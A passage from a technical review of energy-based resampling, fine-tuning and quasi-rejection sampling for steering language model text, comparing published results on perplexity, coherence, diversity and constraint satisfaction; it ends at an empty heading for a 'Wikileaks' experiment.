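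A lower temperature makes unlikely tokens rarer without removing any. At a temperature of 0.97, the most likely a and b texts in the example have probabilities of 0.203 and 0.271, close to the original 0.20 and 0.27, and c still comes first 19.6% of the time. Because the proposal differs from the base model, exact sampling again needs a correcting weight. That weight is finite for every text, so resampling from enough candidates can recover the combined distribution.

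In 2023, Ji and colleagues sampled candidates from a cooled model, with temperatures of 0.97 for Wikipedia text and 0.99 for news. They kept the resampling weights at $e^{-E(x)}$, so their procedure approaches the cooled model times this factor. They lowered the temperature to get better texts within their budget of 25 candidates. They preferred cooling to truncation because perplexity can still be computed, and they used the cooled model in the perplexity formula. But they fitted the weights of their metrics to samples from the uncooled model, so those weights are no longer guaranteed to produce the averages they were meant to match.

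### Coherence against diversity

Ji and colleagues varied the temperature of the proposal and plotted coherence against diversity. They measured coherence as the similarity between the prompt and the continuation, using a neural network that represents sentences as vectors. Diversity falls as a text repeats more sequences of two, three or four words. A lower temperature usually raises coherence and lowers diversity.

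At every level of diversity tested, resampling produced more coherent text than the other decoding methods did across their settings. Lowering the proposal's temperature slightly brought both coherence and diversity close to human level. With GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia, human text scored 62.3 for coherence and 92.5 for diversity, and resampling at a temperature of 0.97 scored 62.5 and 92.2. Top-k with k = 50 scored 60.9 and 87.8, and nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 scored 57.3 and 92.4.

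Part of this advantage comes from the experiment's design, because the energy included both measures and the other sampling methods had only one attempt per text. The sweep better supports the narrower claim that steering can work well with a proposal that excludes no tokens. The exact temperature also seems to matter little within a small range. When the team tried temperatures from 0.96 to 1 and 10 to 100 candidates, choosing the best setting for one metric at a time, coherence stayed between 61.6 and 63.3 and diversity between 92.2 and 94.1.

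The scores suggest that ordinary truncated sampling removes too much. Ji and colleagues also measured how unpredictable each text was under GPT-2 XL. Human Wikipedia text scored 23.2, nucleus samples 17.3, and top-k samples 10.1. Top-k sampling had removed much of the variety of human writing along with the bad part of the tail.

### Does the distortion make text worse?

Besides removing some texts, the top-k restriction changes the relative odds of those that remain, and the evidence on the effect of this change conflicts. According to *Truncation Samplers Are Nested* (2026), Kempton and Burrell (2025) isolated the factor $1/m(x)$, which they call local normalisation distortion, by comparing truncation rules with their globally normalised counterparts. They found that the factor worsens the trade-off between quality and diversity, and that its variation between texts matters but its average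 doesn't, as expected, because a constant factor cancels.

In the Pythia tests of Gareev and colleagues, by contrast, the distorted version was usually closer to human text. The two results may differ because of the models, the measures or the difficulty of sampling from the globally normalised version. Multiplying the weights by $m(x)$ brings the output closer to the stated target, but so far there is no good reason to expect it to improve the text.

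Reinforcement learning tests such corrections more severely because errors accumulate. A model often generates its training texts with truncated sampling, while the training program computes probabilities as if nothing had been truncated. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) found this mismatch uncorrected in 7 of the 55 training setups that disclosed their sampler. In single runs of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the entropy of the model's token choices, a measure of its uncertainty, ended at 3.63 with truncation and 0.69 without it. The truncated run already used importance ratios, but they didn't prevent the drift. Rescaling the trained model's probabilities over the same permitted tokens lowered the final entropy to 0.54.

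*Stale but Stable* (2026) describes the same two remedies, applying the sampler's restriction to the target as well or switching it off, and uses the second in its experiments. These findings concern training, where a model changes in response to its own samples, so they don't directly measure what happens in resampling. But they suggest that making the proposal and the target agree is more reliable than using weights to correct a mismatch.

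### Treating the restriction as part of the target

One can make them agree by taking the restricted model as the base model. The target is then $r(x)\,e^{-E(x)}$ by definition, the usual weights are exact, and all the earlier results hold with $r$ in place of $b$. Xefteri and colleagues explicitly allow this. They treat the language model as a prior, and users may apply nucleus sampling or a lower temperature to it to express preferences unrelated to the property they are steering towards.

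There are good reasons to restrict the base model to its top-k tokens. When two outputs have the same energy, the combined distribution keeps the base model's odds between them, including its errors in the tail, which few people want. Many people also already use truncated sampling, so for them the restricted model is the natural starting point.

Some recent theory also gives the token-level rules a firmer basis. In *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, Ji and colleagues show that greedy decoding and temperature sampling exactly solve an optimisation problem that balances a token's score against a regularisation term. *Foundations of Top-k Decoding For Language Models* (2025) describes top-k as widely used but previously without a precise theory, and derives it as one member of a larger family of rules. These results justify the choice made at one position, but they don't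 show that multiplying the resulting probabilities across positions gives sensible odds between whole texts, which is where the factor $1/m(x)$ appears.

Whether the restriction is a reasonable part of the target therefore depends on the energy. If the energy measures general quality and the base model is weak, cutting the tail probably removes more bad texts than good ones, and k = 10 is defensible as long as nobody presents the output as a sample from the unrestricted combined distribution. If the energy favors something rare, k = 10 is a poor choice. For example, a required technical term may have a probability of 1% at the right position and still rank eleventh, in which case the restricted model would never write it there, however many candidates are sampled.

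## Whether resampling makes text better when the energy measures quality

Two teams have directly tested whether resampling with a quality energy improves text. In 2020, Deng and colleagues used base models with 203 million parameters, and Bakhtin and colleagues described the same experiments at greater length. In 2023, Ji and colleagues used GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and Meta's OPT-6.7B (6.7 billion). These models are very small by 2026 standards, and their text often drifts off topic or repeats itself. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the method can work, but weaker evidence of how much it would help a current model.

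### Fluency, coherence, diversity and resemblance to human text

In fluent text, each sentence is natural and grammatical. Neither study had a dedicated automatic score for fluency, but Ji and colleagues asked people to judge it. The probability a language model assigns to text can be a badly misleading measure of fluency. When GPT-2 XL continued Wikipedia articles by greedy decoding, its text had a perplexity of only 2.3 under the same model, compared with 23.2 for human text. Yet 61% of the four-token sequences in the greedy text were duplicates.

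Coherent text stays on topic and doesn't contradict itself, but the similarity score that Ji and colleagues used for coherence measures only whether it stays on topic. One of their resampled continuations, about Chad, describes a "temperate rainless climate and abundant rainfall". It gives the country a population of about 8 million, then 50 million workers. A text like this can score well because it is still about Chad.

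Diversity here means variety within one text. Let $r_n$ be the share of $n$-token sequences in a text that duplicate earlier ones. The diversity score is $(1-r_2)(1-r_3)(1-r_4)$, so a text with duplicate shares of 6%, 1.5% and 0.5% for two-, three- and four-token sequences scores 0.94 × 0.985 × 0.995, or about 92%. Neither study measured whether a model gives varied answers when asked the same thing several times.

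Perplexity on human writing and machine-text detectors are two ways to measure resemblance to human text, and they catch opposite failures. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts what people write, while a detector looks for signs of a machine in what the model writes. A model that could write only one flawless news report would pass the detector every time, but its perplexity on any other report would be infinite.

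MAUVE, a score introduced in 2021, covers both failures. It uses a language model to turn each text into a vector, groups similar vectors, and compares how human and generated texts are spread over the groups. The score falls if the model writes kinds of text that people don't, or never writes kinds that people do. The highest possible score is 100.

### Estimating perplexity without the partition function

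The log-probability of a human continuation under the combined distribution is

$$\ln p(x) = \ln b(x) - E(x) - \ln Z$$

The base model gives the first term and the energy network the second. The third needs the partition function for that prompt, which is the average of $e^{-E}$ over everything the base model might write next. Deng and colleagues estimated its logarithm from $n$ sampled continuations:

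$$T_n = \ln\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-E(x_i)}\right)$$

On average this estimate is too low, because the logarithm of an average exceeds the average of the logarithms. The shortfall is roughly $c/n$ for some constant $c$. A second estimate, $(2n-1)T_n - 2(n-1)T_{n-1}$, reverses the sign of this error, since

$$(2n-1)\left(\ln Z - \frac{c}{n}\right) - 2(n-1)\left(\ln Z - \frac{c}{n-1}\right) = \ln Z + \frac{c}{n}$$

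Suppose $e^{-E}$ is 1 or 3 with equal probability, so that $Z = 2$ and $\ln Z = 0.693$. With two samples, the first estimate averages 0.621 and the second 0.765, so the true value lies between the two averages. The theorem as printed has $Z$ where it should have $\ln Z$, which is a notational slip.

If the estimate of $\ln Z$ is too low, human text looks more probable than it is and the perplexity comes out too low. The first estimate has this bias for every $n$. The second is biased toward too high a perplexity, but only if $n$ is large enough, so with too few samples both ends of the published range could be too low. The estimates agreed closely with the exact probabilities at the last of the 40 positions, but that is the easiest position to estimate.

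Deng and colleagues gave each model 120 tokens of a news article and measured its perplexity on the next 40. They calculated the perplexity ranges from 100,000 samples.

| Model | Parameters | Perplexity on news |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, 24 layers | 203 million | 14.89 |
| Larger plain model, 24 layers | 408 million | 13.92 |
| Base model with left-to-right energy | 406 million | 13.81–13.82 |
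| Base model with two-way energy | 406 million | 12.38–12.42 |
| Base model with larger two-way energy, pretrained on outside data | 558 million | 12.10–12.16 |

The last model has the best score, but its energy network started from RoBERTa, which had been pretrained on additional text. The fairest comparison is between the two-way energy without outside data and the larger plain model, which have almost the same number of parameters. The combined distribution's score is still better by about 1.5 points.

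An energy network that processes text only from left to right, like the base model, barely improves on the larger plain model. Most of the gain appears only when the network can use the words on both sides of each token. This is an advantage of scoring finished texts, since the later words don't exist yet while a model is generating a text.

On fiction, which had much less training data, the larger plain model had a perplexity of 18.24, slightly worse than the 24-layer base model's 18.14. The energy function pretrained on outside data reduced perplexity to about 15.2.

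### How many candidates the perplexity gain implies

Lowering perplexity from 14.89 to about 12.1 gains about 0.205 nats per token, or 8.2 nats over 40 tokens. A typical human continuation is therefore about $e^{8.2} \approx 3{,}600$ times as probable under the combined distribution as under the base model. If texts drawn from the combined distribution have a similar ratio, the rule of Chatterjee and Diaconis implies that resampling needs at least a few thousand candidates per text. Deng and colleagues used 10,000.

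The perplexities are for the unrestricted combined distribution, but people rated text from the sampler with k = 10, so neither result confirms the other.

### What people preferred

Deng and colleagues showed crowdworkers two continuations of each of 333 news prompts and asked which was more reasonable. Three people voted on each pair, and the continuation with more votes won. All the models used k = 10.

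| Resampled text from | Compared with | Prompts on which raters preferred the resampled text |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right energy | Base model | 52.9% |
| Two-way energy | Base model | 56.3% |
| Larger two-way energy, outside data | Base model | 58.9% |
| Two-way energy | Larger plain model | 57.9% |
| Larger two-way energy, outside data | Larger plain model | 59.9% |
| Two-way energy, 24-layer base | Larger plain model, 24 layers | 56.2% |

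The results for the two-way energies are statistically significant, but the effects are modest. With 333 prompts, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way. When raters compared the best model's continuations with human ones, they chose the human continuation for only 55% of prompts, but at 40 tokens, the continuations gave a model little opportunity to become incoherent.

Lower perplexity didn't reliably lead to better ratings. The larger plain model with 12 layers had a perplexity almost two points below that of its base model, yet raters showed no clear preference for it. They preferred it on 47% of prompts, and either preferred it or called a tie on 55%. The left-to-right energy also lowered perplexity without a significant gain in ratings. Deng and colleagues suspect that left-to-right models share faults that people notice easily, and that these faults hide the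 improvement.

The choice of raters may have favoured the method. Crowdworkers were first tested on telling real text from machine text, and only the half who did best, 26 people, went on to the main experiment. This made the votes more reliable, but it also selected people who are good at the task the energy network was trained to do.

The comparison also doesn't adjust for the amount of computation used. Each resampled text required 10,000 candidates from a model with 203 million parameters, while each competitor generated only one text. Computation per token is roughly proportional to model size, so the same amount of computation could have produced a single text from a plain model with about two trillion parameters.

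### Repetition and a separate detector

Resampled texts contained slightly fewer repeated sequences of two, three or four tokens than the base model's texts, but still more than human ones. To see how the energy did this, the team estimated next-token probabilities for a few prompts by sampling 10,000 endings for each of 128 possible tokens. After "a legally binding and", the base model repeated "binding" with probability 0.39 and "legally" with probability 0.33. Under the combined distribution, these probabilities fell to 0.18 and 0.17, but the two words were still the most likely to come next.

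Bakhtin and colleagues also ran the texts through a separate detector of machine writing. It misclassified 17.8% of the base model's texts as human writing, compared with 31.8% of the resampled ones. This is a large improvement, though the detector still correctly identified most of the resampled texts.

The detector is only partly independent of the energy. Bakhtin and colleagues say that its training texts came from "an entirely different set of generators", but elsewhere they describe training it on text from a model with the same architecture as their 203-million-parameter base model. The detector was also the same kind of network as the energy and was trained for the same task. The test shows that the energy didn't just exploit quirks of one training run, but a detector of another design, or one trained on resampled text, might have found flaws that both networks missed.

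### Matching nine averages

Ji and colleagues took a different approach. Instead of training a network to recognise human text, they chose nine measures and made their averages match those of human writing:

- the share of duplicate sequences of two, three and four tokens (three measures)
- how often a token already appears among the previous 8, 16 or 32 tokens (three measures)
- coherence with the prompt
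- diversity
- information content, which is the perplexity of the generated text under GPT-2 XL

These aren't nine separate qualities, since diversity is calculated from the first three measures, and the next three also concern repetition.

The fitting procedure adjusts the weights of the nine measures until the combined relative error in their averages is below 0.1%. This takes under a minute once the sample texts exist, and runs from different starting weights ended at almost the same solution.

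### Why an exact match lowers perplexity

As proved earlier, matching the averages of human text exactly raises the average log-probability of that text by $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, b)$, which is positive unless the base model already matched them.

Suppose 20% of a base model's texts contain an obvious repetition, compared with 5% of human texts. The fit gives repetitive texts an energy of $\ln 4.75 \approx 1.56$, which brings their share down to 5%. A human text without repetition becomes 0.95/0.80 ≈ 1.19 times as probable, and one with repetition a quarter as probable. The average gain is

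$$0.95 \ln\frac{0.95}{0.80} + 0.05 \ln\frac{0.05}{0.20} \approx 0.094 \text{ nats}$$

The improvement is certain but small. Over 40 tokens, it would lower a perplexity of 20 to about 19.95. The method aims for the human level of repetition instead of the lowest possible level because a ban on repetition would give zero probability to the 5% of human texts in this example that repeat themselves, and perplexity would become infinite.

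The experiment meets the theorem's conditions only approximately. The human averages came from 512 development texts, and the sampler used a cooled base model, although the weights had been fitted to the uncooled one. In addition, fitting normalises the weights over all its sample texts together, while generation normalises them among the candidates for a single prompt.

Ji and colleagues report that perplexity on Wikipedia fell from 23.1 to 22.0 for GPT-2 XL and from 16.4 to 16.2 for OPT-6.7B. On news, it fell from 13.9 to 13.1 for GPT-2 XL and from 10.8 to 10.2 for OPT-6.7B. These figures may be unreliable because the formula in their appendix has two errors. It estimates the partition function from the human test texts alone instead of from everything the model could write, and it subtracts the function's logarithm once for the whole test set instead of once per text. With this formula,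 adding the same constant to every energy would change the perplexity, even though it can't change the distribution. The code that produced the published numbers may be correct, but the theorem is better evidence.

Even if the numbers are right, resampling from 25 candidates can't reach the distribution they describe. A drop in perplexity from 23.1 to 22.0 is 0.049 nats per token, or about 7 nats over 150 tokens. By the theorem, the target would be about 7 nats from the base model, but resampling from 25 candidates can move the output distribution by at most $\ln 25 \approx 3.2$ nats.

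### Optimised metrics and independent evidence

For GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia, resampling brought nearly every measure close to the human average. The energy included every measure in the table except the one in the last row.

| Measure | In the energy? | Human text | Nucleus sampling | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate four-token sequences | Yes | 0.48% | 1.19% | 0.42% |
| Token seen in the previous 32 | Yes | 21.3% | 20.0% | 22.5% |
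| Coherence | Yes | 62.3 | 57.3 | 62.5 |
| Information content | Yes | 23.2 | 17.3 | 22.8 |
| MAUVE | No | – | 78.3 | 88.1 |

The first four rows are circular as evidence of quality, because any successful fit would give similar results. They do show that the optimisation worked and that the base model could write texts with these properties.

An experiment that removed measures from the energy supports the same conclusion. Without the coherence measure, the coherence score fell from 62.5 to 57.6, about the level of nucleus sampling. Without the three duplicate-sequence measures, the share of duplicate four-token sequences rose from 0.42% to 3.57%. Without the information content measure, the information content score fell from 22.8 to 19.9. Removing the diversity measure alone made little difference, because the duplicate-sequence measures already controlled diversity. Improvements in one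 quality mostly didn't carry over to the others, so there's little reason to expect gains in qualities nobody measured, such as truth.

MAUVE is better evidence. On Wikipedia, the best competing method was contrastive search, which penalises tokens that resemble earlier ones and scored 83.3. With OPT-6.7B, resampling scored 90.7 and contrastive search again scored 83.3. The differences on news were small because most methods already scored above 95. MAUVE isn't completely independent of the energy, since both use GPT-2 XL, and a set of texts with human-like repetition and topics will naturally score as more human.

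Ji and colleagues also applied the method to a model that summarises news articles. On ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with human reference summaries, resampled summaries scored 41.9, against 40.9 for contrastive search and 38.7 for top-k sampling. The energy function did not include any measure of this overlap. But the researchers did not test beam search, the usual method for summaries, which keeps several partial texts and extends the most probable ones.

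### Human comparisons in the 2023 study

Three crowdworkers compared GPT-2 XL's continuations of 100 Wikipedia prompts. Besides nucleus sampling and contrastive search, the competing methods were typical decoding, which favours tokens whose surprisal is close to the average under the model's predictions, and contrastive decoding, which favours tokens to which a large model assigns a much higher probability than a small one does. Each cell gives the percentages of judgements that resampling won and lost, and the rest were ties.

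| Compared with | Fluency | Coherence | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling | 54–33 | 66–15 | 45–30 |
| Typical decoding | 53–30 | 62–19 | 44–23 |
| Contrastive search | 53–34 | 47–29 | 41–33 |
| Contrastive decoding | 54–35 | 48–36 | 48–27 |

People preferred the resampled texts in every comparison, by the widest margins for coherence against nucleus sampling and typical decoding. The automatic measure also put these two methods well below resampling, at 57.3 and 54.9 against 62.5. It matched people's preferences less closely for the other two methods. Contrastive search scored a similarly low 56.9 but lost by much less, and contrastive decoding lost even though it scored 68.7, higher than resampling.

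The rating procedure weakens this evidence somewhat. The researchers told raters to count repetition against fluency and redundancy against informativeness, both of which the energy already controlled. They also sent back ratings they considered obviously wrong, such as a higher fluency rating for the more repetitive text. This removes careless answers but also pushes the ratings towards the researchers' own idea of quality. Unlike Deng and colleagues, the researchers didn't compare the resampled texts with human-written ones.

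### The effect of more candidates

When Ji and colleagues increased the number of candidates, with the temperature fixed at 1, the averages generally moved closer to those of human text. Coherence and the repetition of recent tokens leveled off after a few candidates, while diversity and information content needed more.

They chose 25 candidates as a compromise. Writing and scoring them in parallel took 12.6 seconds on one graphics processor, 35% longer than the 9.3 seconds for a single greedy text, even though the model generated 25 times as many tokens.

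### The dependence on a strong base model

Resampling can only return texts that the base model wrote, so it can't make up for a weak base model. Bakhtin and colleagues give the extreme example of a base model that chooses every token uniformly at random. The number of candidates needed to get one good sentence then grows exponentially with the sentence's length.

When the base model is stronger, resampling needs fewer candidates but improves the text less. Let $L$ be the KL divergence of human text from the base model, which falls as the base model improves. If the residual energy is perfect, the combined distribution equals the distribution of human text. The average log-probability of a human text then rises by $L$, and resampling needs roughly $e^L$ candidates.

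Longer texts, however, need far more candidates for the same gain per token. A gain of 0.205 nats per token amounts to 8.2 nats over 40 tokens but 33 nats over 160, which would require more than $10^{14}$ candidates. For texts much longer than the short continuations Deng and colleagues used, resampling complete texts therefore can't deliver the full perplexity gain they measured. Such texts require either weaker steering, as in the experiments of Ji and colleagues, or a method that steers the text as it is generated.

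Both studies contain some evidence on whether the gain shrinks with a better base model. Deng and colleagues tested two base models of the same size, one with 12 layers and one with 24. The 24-layer model was better, with a perplexity of 14.89 on news text, compared with 17.57 for the 12-layer model. Adding a two-way energy network with 125 million parameters and no outside data lowered perplexity by 17% for the weaker model and 13% for the stronger one. With a larger energy network pretrained on outside data, the reductions were about 20% and 18.5%. The gain was slightly smaller for the better base model with both energy networks, but the difference was less with the larger, pretrained one.

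Ji and colleagues report mixed results across model sizes. On Wikipedia, perplexity fell by 4.8% for GPT-2 XL but only 1.2% for the larger OPT-6.7B. On news, it fell by close to 6% for both. The lead over nucleus sampling in MAUVE was slightly larger for OPT-6.7B, at 10.6 points compared with 9.8 for GPT-2 XL.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

No one seems to have published a repeat of either experiment with a current large model. The early energies got much of their advantage from loops and sudden changes of topic, which are now much rarer, so the same energies would probably add less. Newer work suggests that selection can still improve text when the energy contains information that the base model lacks or doesn't use, such as the judgement of experienced writers.

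Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained reward models to score professional writers' edits of about 1,000 paragraphs by language models above the originals. On a benchmark of 4,729 judgements about which of two texts is better written, the best reward model reached 74% accuracy. General-purpose models such as GPT-4o and o1 scored below or only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing, and did particularly badly when comparing human with machine writing. An energy based on such a model's judgements of which text is better would have been close to useless for improving writing quality.

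Chakrabarty and colleagues then had a language model produce several edited versions of a draft and used the reward model to choose the best. Nine experienced writers agreed with the reward model's preferences 66% of the time, and 72.2% when the scores differed by more than one point on a ten-point scale, so selection should be most reliable when the candidates differ clearly in quality. The candidates were edits rather than fresh samples, and the program always took the one with the highest score, so this was best-of-n selection, not sampling from a combined distribution. It is still good evidence that selection can improve style in models that already write fluently.

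The choice of energy still matters a great deal. *From Coarse to Fine* (2026) tested how well reward models judge whether writing meets detailed requirements. On the measure where the models differed most, human annotators scored 79.4, a specialised 7-billion-parameter model scored 78.0, and a general 72-billion-parameter model acting as judge scored 78.7. Two general-purpose reward models scored only 32.9 and 45.3. Good energies for this narrower task now exist, but a standard reward model may be a poor one.

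Training experiments provide evidence that whole-text information still helps newer base models. In *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) extend the matching of averages from nine measures to thousands of features. They take the features from the internal activity of a frozen copy of the model and train the model until its own texts have the same average features as real ones. The experiments did not include a KL penalty. With one, the ideal result would again be a combined distribution whose energy is a weighted sum of the features.

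Jelassi and colleagues tested feature matching on Qwen2.5, a family of open models released in 2024. After feature matching on programming questions and answers, the 1.5-billion-parameter version had a loss of 0.207 nats per token on unseen examples, compared with 0.289 after ordinary next-token training and 0.338 before any extra training. Ordinary training directly minimises this loss, yet feature matching lowered it further. The result fits the guarantee that matching averages improves prediction, although they explain it by a different approximation.

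The gain persisted as the models grew. On a standard set of programming problems, the model with 1.5 billion parameters went from solving 35% to 49%, the one with 3 billion from 37% to 60%, and the one with 7 billion from 55% to 69%. These figures measure correct code rather than good prose, and the method changes the model's parameters instead of selecting among its outputs. Still, the results make it less likely that whole-text scoring helped early models only because they were weak.

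Residual energies with resampling have more recently been used in diffusion language models, which start from a masked or scrambled text and restore it over many steps instead of writing from left to right. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) lists the 2020 method beside a newer diffusion method, the Energy-based Diffusion Language Model. According to *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025), the diffusion model proposes several complete texts at each step, an energy function scores them, and the program draws one with probability proportional to $e^{-E}$. That text then guides the next step.

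Diffusion models usually predict the missing tokens separately, so their proposals can combine words that don't fit together. An energy computed on the whole text therefore has more to correct than it would with an autoregressive model of similar quality. A pretrained autoregressive model can supply this energy and score the candidates that the diffusion model generates.

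## Satisfying a constraint and keeping the text fluent

Steering often targets a property other than quality. A user may want every text to contain a certain word, stay on a topic or avoid harmful content, or may want half of a set of biographies to be about women. Meeting such a constraint often makes the outputs less fluent. This can happen because the property is rare in good text, the steering is too strong, or the sampler doesn't reach its target distribution.

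### The cost of a rare property

If every output must meet a requirement, the combined distribution is $-\ln Z$ nats from the base model, where $Z$ is the share of the base model's texts that meet it. The table's last column gives the share of outputs that can meet the requirement when a program picks each output from 25 candidates.

| Requirement | Share of base texts that meet it | Cost (nats) | Average draws per success | Limit with 25 candidates |
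|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban something found in 10% of texts | 90% | 0.105 | 1.1 | almost 100% |
| Demand something found in 10% | 10% | 2.3 | 10 | 93% |
| Demand something found in 1% | 1% | 4.6 | 100 | 22% |
| Demand something found in 1 of 10,000 | 0.01% | 9.2 | 10,000 | 0.25% |

No energy function can exceed the limits in the last column, because in all other cases none of the 25 candidates has the property.

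Bans on harmful content therefore change the model's output distribution little on average, but they change it much more for difficult prompts. If a provocative prompt leads the base model to write something harmful 95% of the time, the ban produces a KL divergence of 3.0 nats from the base model for that prompt, and all 25 candidates are harmful 28% of the time. When that happens, the program needs a fallback, such as a refusal.

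Combining requirements usually makes them harder to meet. Eikema and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 that writes short biographies. About 1.8% of its texts were about scientists, 7.5% about women and 0.14% about women scientists, which is almost exactly the product of the first two shares. When properties are independent like this, their negative log probabilities add up. Accepting alternatives makes a requirement easier to meet. Dai and Du give the energy for "A or B" as $-\ln(e^{-E_A} + e^{-E_B})$. If ten words each appear in 1 text of 10,000, and rarely together, the negative log probability of a text containing any of them is about 6.9 nats, compared with 9.2 for one particular word.

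Balancing groups is much cheaper than excluding one. Raising the share of women in these biographies from 7.5% to 50% costs

$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.075} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.925} \approx 0.64 \text{ nats}$$

compared with 2.6 nats for writing only about women.

### Three causes of lost fluency

A property that is rare in the base model's texts makes sampling slow, but its rarity alone doesn't make the text worse. The exact target of a hard constraint consists of the base model's own texts that have the property, in their original proportions. Fluency suffers only if the property is more common in bad text than in good text. Suppose 5% of a base model's texts are garbled, and a strange word appears in 1% of the garbled texts but only 0.01% of the others. If the constraint is to include that word, even a perfect sampler would return garbled text 84% of the time.

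Using few candidates limits this damage, because $n$ candidates can raise the share of any kind of text at most $n$-fold. With 25 candidates, bad text that makes up 0.1% of the base model's output can reach at most 2.5%. The same limit also prevents 25 candidates from satisfying a rare constraint.

Steering too strongly is a problem with graded energies. Suppose the energy of a review is $-\ln c(x)$, where $c(x)$ is a classifier's estimate that the review is positive. A warm review might score 0.9 and a gushing one 0.999. At $\lambda = 1$, this difference raises the odds of the gushing review relative to the warm one by 11%. At $\lambda = 0.01$, it raises them 34,000-fold, which can outweigh a large drop in base probability even though both reviews were already positive. A larger $\lambda$ avoids this, as does an energy that depends only on whether $c(x)$ passes a threshold.

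A sampler can also produce poor text even when its target distribution is good. Rejection sampling can reveal this when there is enough compute to run it, since it draws exactly from the target. If its outputs are fluent and those of another sampler with the same target are not, the other sampler is causing the problem.

### Fine-tuning towards the combined distribution

Resampling incurs the cost of a rare property again for every output. In 2020, Khalifa and colleagues instead trained a copy of the base model to imitate the combined distribution, so that most of the cost falls before use. Their procedure repeats four steps:

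1. Draw a text $x$ from a proposal $q$, which is the base model at first.
2. Compute its importance weight, $b(x)\,e^{-E(x)}/q(x)$.
3. Adjust the trained model to make $x$ more probable, in proportion to the weight.
4. Periodically estimate whether the trained model is closer to the target than $q$ is, and if so, use it as the new proposal.

The weights allow texts from $q$ to be used as if they came from the target. If $q$ were equal to the target, all weights would be the same and the procedure would be ordinary training on examples. The fourth step matters most for rare properties, because the base model at first produces almost no texts with a positive weight. In tests with three words of different frequency, training was slower without this step, and the slowdown was greatest for the rarest word.

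The main experiments used the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and 17 separate requirements. Nine demanded a single word, from "US", which the model used in 7 texts of 1,000, to "amusing", which it used in 6 of 100,000. Four demanded any word from a list on a topic such as politics or kitchens, and four used a classifier, for example for very positive text. Khalifa and colleagues compared their method with three kinds of reinforcement learning:

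- Training on the requirement alone met it early but moved far from GPT-2. For very positive text, the outputs included strings such as "performance performance performance".
- Training to maximise the target probability of each output made the model return the single most probable text that qualified. In the same test, all 10,000 samples thanked the reader for supporting journalism.
- Training on the requirement with a KL penalty met it slightly more often than the new method did, but was unstable and often lost variety. Two sentences made up 80% of 10,000 samples.

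The repeated sentences are fluent, so perplexity would not reveal the failure. Training with a KL penalty targets a distribution that combines the base model with the reward, and in it, equally rewarded texts keep the relative probabilities they had under the base model. The 80% repetition therefore shows that training did not reach this distribution, and a different energy would not fix that.

The new method stayed closest to GPT-2 and had the best diversity overall, but it didn't fully meet the requirements. Eikema and colleagues later tested a model trained this way to use "amazing", a word found in about 1 of 1,000 GPT-2 texts, and the word appeared in 63% of the model's texts. The method also fell short of requirements on averages. When the goal was for 50% of biographies to be about women, the share rose from 7.4% to about 36%. When the goal was 40% science and 40% art, training raised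 science from 1.5% to 20% and art from about 10% to 32%.

To test whether the training procedure was the cause, Khalifa and colleagues sampled a million texts from GPT-2, kept the 4,600 that contained "amazing" and used most of these for ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-2. When the model best predicted the held-out examples, 56% of its own texts contained the word. Further training raised that share but worsened the predictions, which suggests that the model was memorising its examples. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that strict constraints are hard to impose without moving far from the original model. The small number of examples could also explain the result, and they did not test whether more examples would raise the figure.

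They also measured fluency when the model had to continue short openings such as "The pizza" in a positive or negative tone. PPLM adjusts GPT-2's internal activity during generation. Users direct CTRL, a model about 14 times larger, with built-in codes.

| Method | Positive when asked | Perplexity | Negative when asked | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned towards the combined distribution | 56% | 13.5 | 51% | 13.6 |
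| PPLM | 52% | 29.3 | 14% | 27.7 |
| CTRL, same sampling settings | 28% | 76.5 | 16% | 82.1 |
| CTRL, its recommended settings | 78% | 26.8 | 44% | 28.5 |

The perplexities probably exaggerate the advantage, because they were computed with a small GPT-2, like the one Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned. Still, PPLM's published samples do contain more repetition and broken text.

### Quasi-rejection sampling

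A model that meets a requirement 63% of the time is still a far better source of candidates than one that meets it 0.1% of the time, so Eikema and colleagues used the fine-tuned models as proposals and corrected their errors by sampling. Ordinary rejection sampling needs an upper limit on the importance weight, which is usually unknown for such proposals and may not exist. Quasi-rejection sampling replaces this limit with a positive number $\beta$ that the user chooses. Let $P(x) = b(x)\,e^{-E(x)/\lambda}$ be the unnormalised target.

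1. Draw a text $x$ from the proposal $q$.
2. Accept it with probability $\min\left(1, \frac{P(x)}{\beta q(x)}\right)$.
3. If it fails, discard it and draw again.

The accepted texts have the distribution

$$p_\beta(x) = \frac{\min(P(x),\, \beta q(x))}{Z_\beta}$$

where $Z_\beta$ is the sum of the numerators over all texts. The acceptance rate, which is the share of draws that the program keeps, is $Z_\beta/\beta$. A larger $\beta$ gives a more accurate output but lowers this rate.

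The error comes from texts whose weight $P(x)/q(x)$ exceeds $\beta$, because the procedure caps their probability. All other texts keep their unnormalised probability and gain slightly when the program rescales the total to one. The total variation distance from the target therefore can't exceed the target probability of the texts above the cap:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(p, p_\beta) \le p\left(\frac{P(x)}{q(x)} > \beta\right)$$

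In the four-text example with the base model as proposal, exact rejection sampling corresponds to $\beta = 2.718$ and takes 5.9 draws per output. Lowering $\beta$ to 1 reduces this to 2.6 draws on average, but the program then returns text D, the only text that exceeds the cap, 13% of the time instead of 29%. The distance from the target is 0.16, and the bound is 0.29.

A program can estimate both the distance and the acceptance rate from a large set of proposals before choosing $\beta$. Eikema and colleagues also give a version that keeps $\beta$ as large as a chosen minimum acceptance rate allows. Their estimates used a million texts, and ten repetitions on the biographies gave consistent results. But like the effective sample size, the estimates contain no information about texts that the proposal never produced. In one experiment, the proposal was a translation program restricted to its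 30 most likely tokens at each step, so the estimated distances describe only the part of the target that this program could produce.

### The "Wikileaks" experiment

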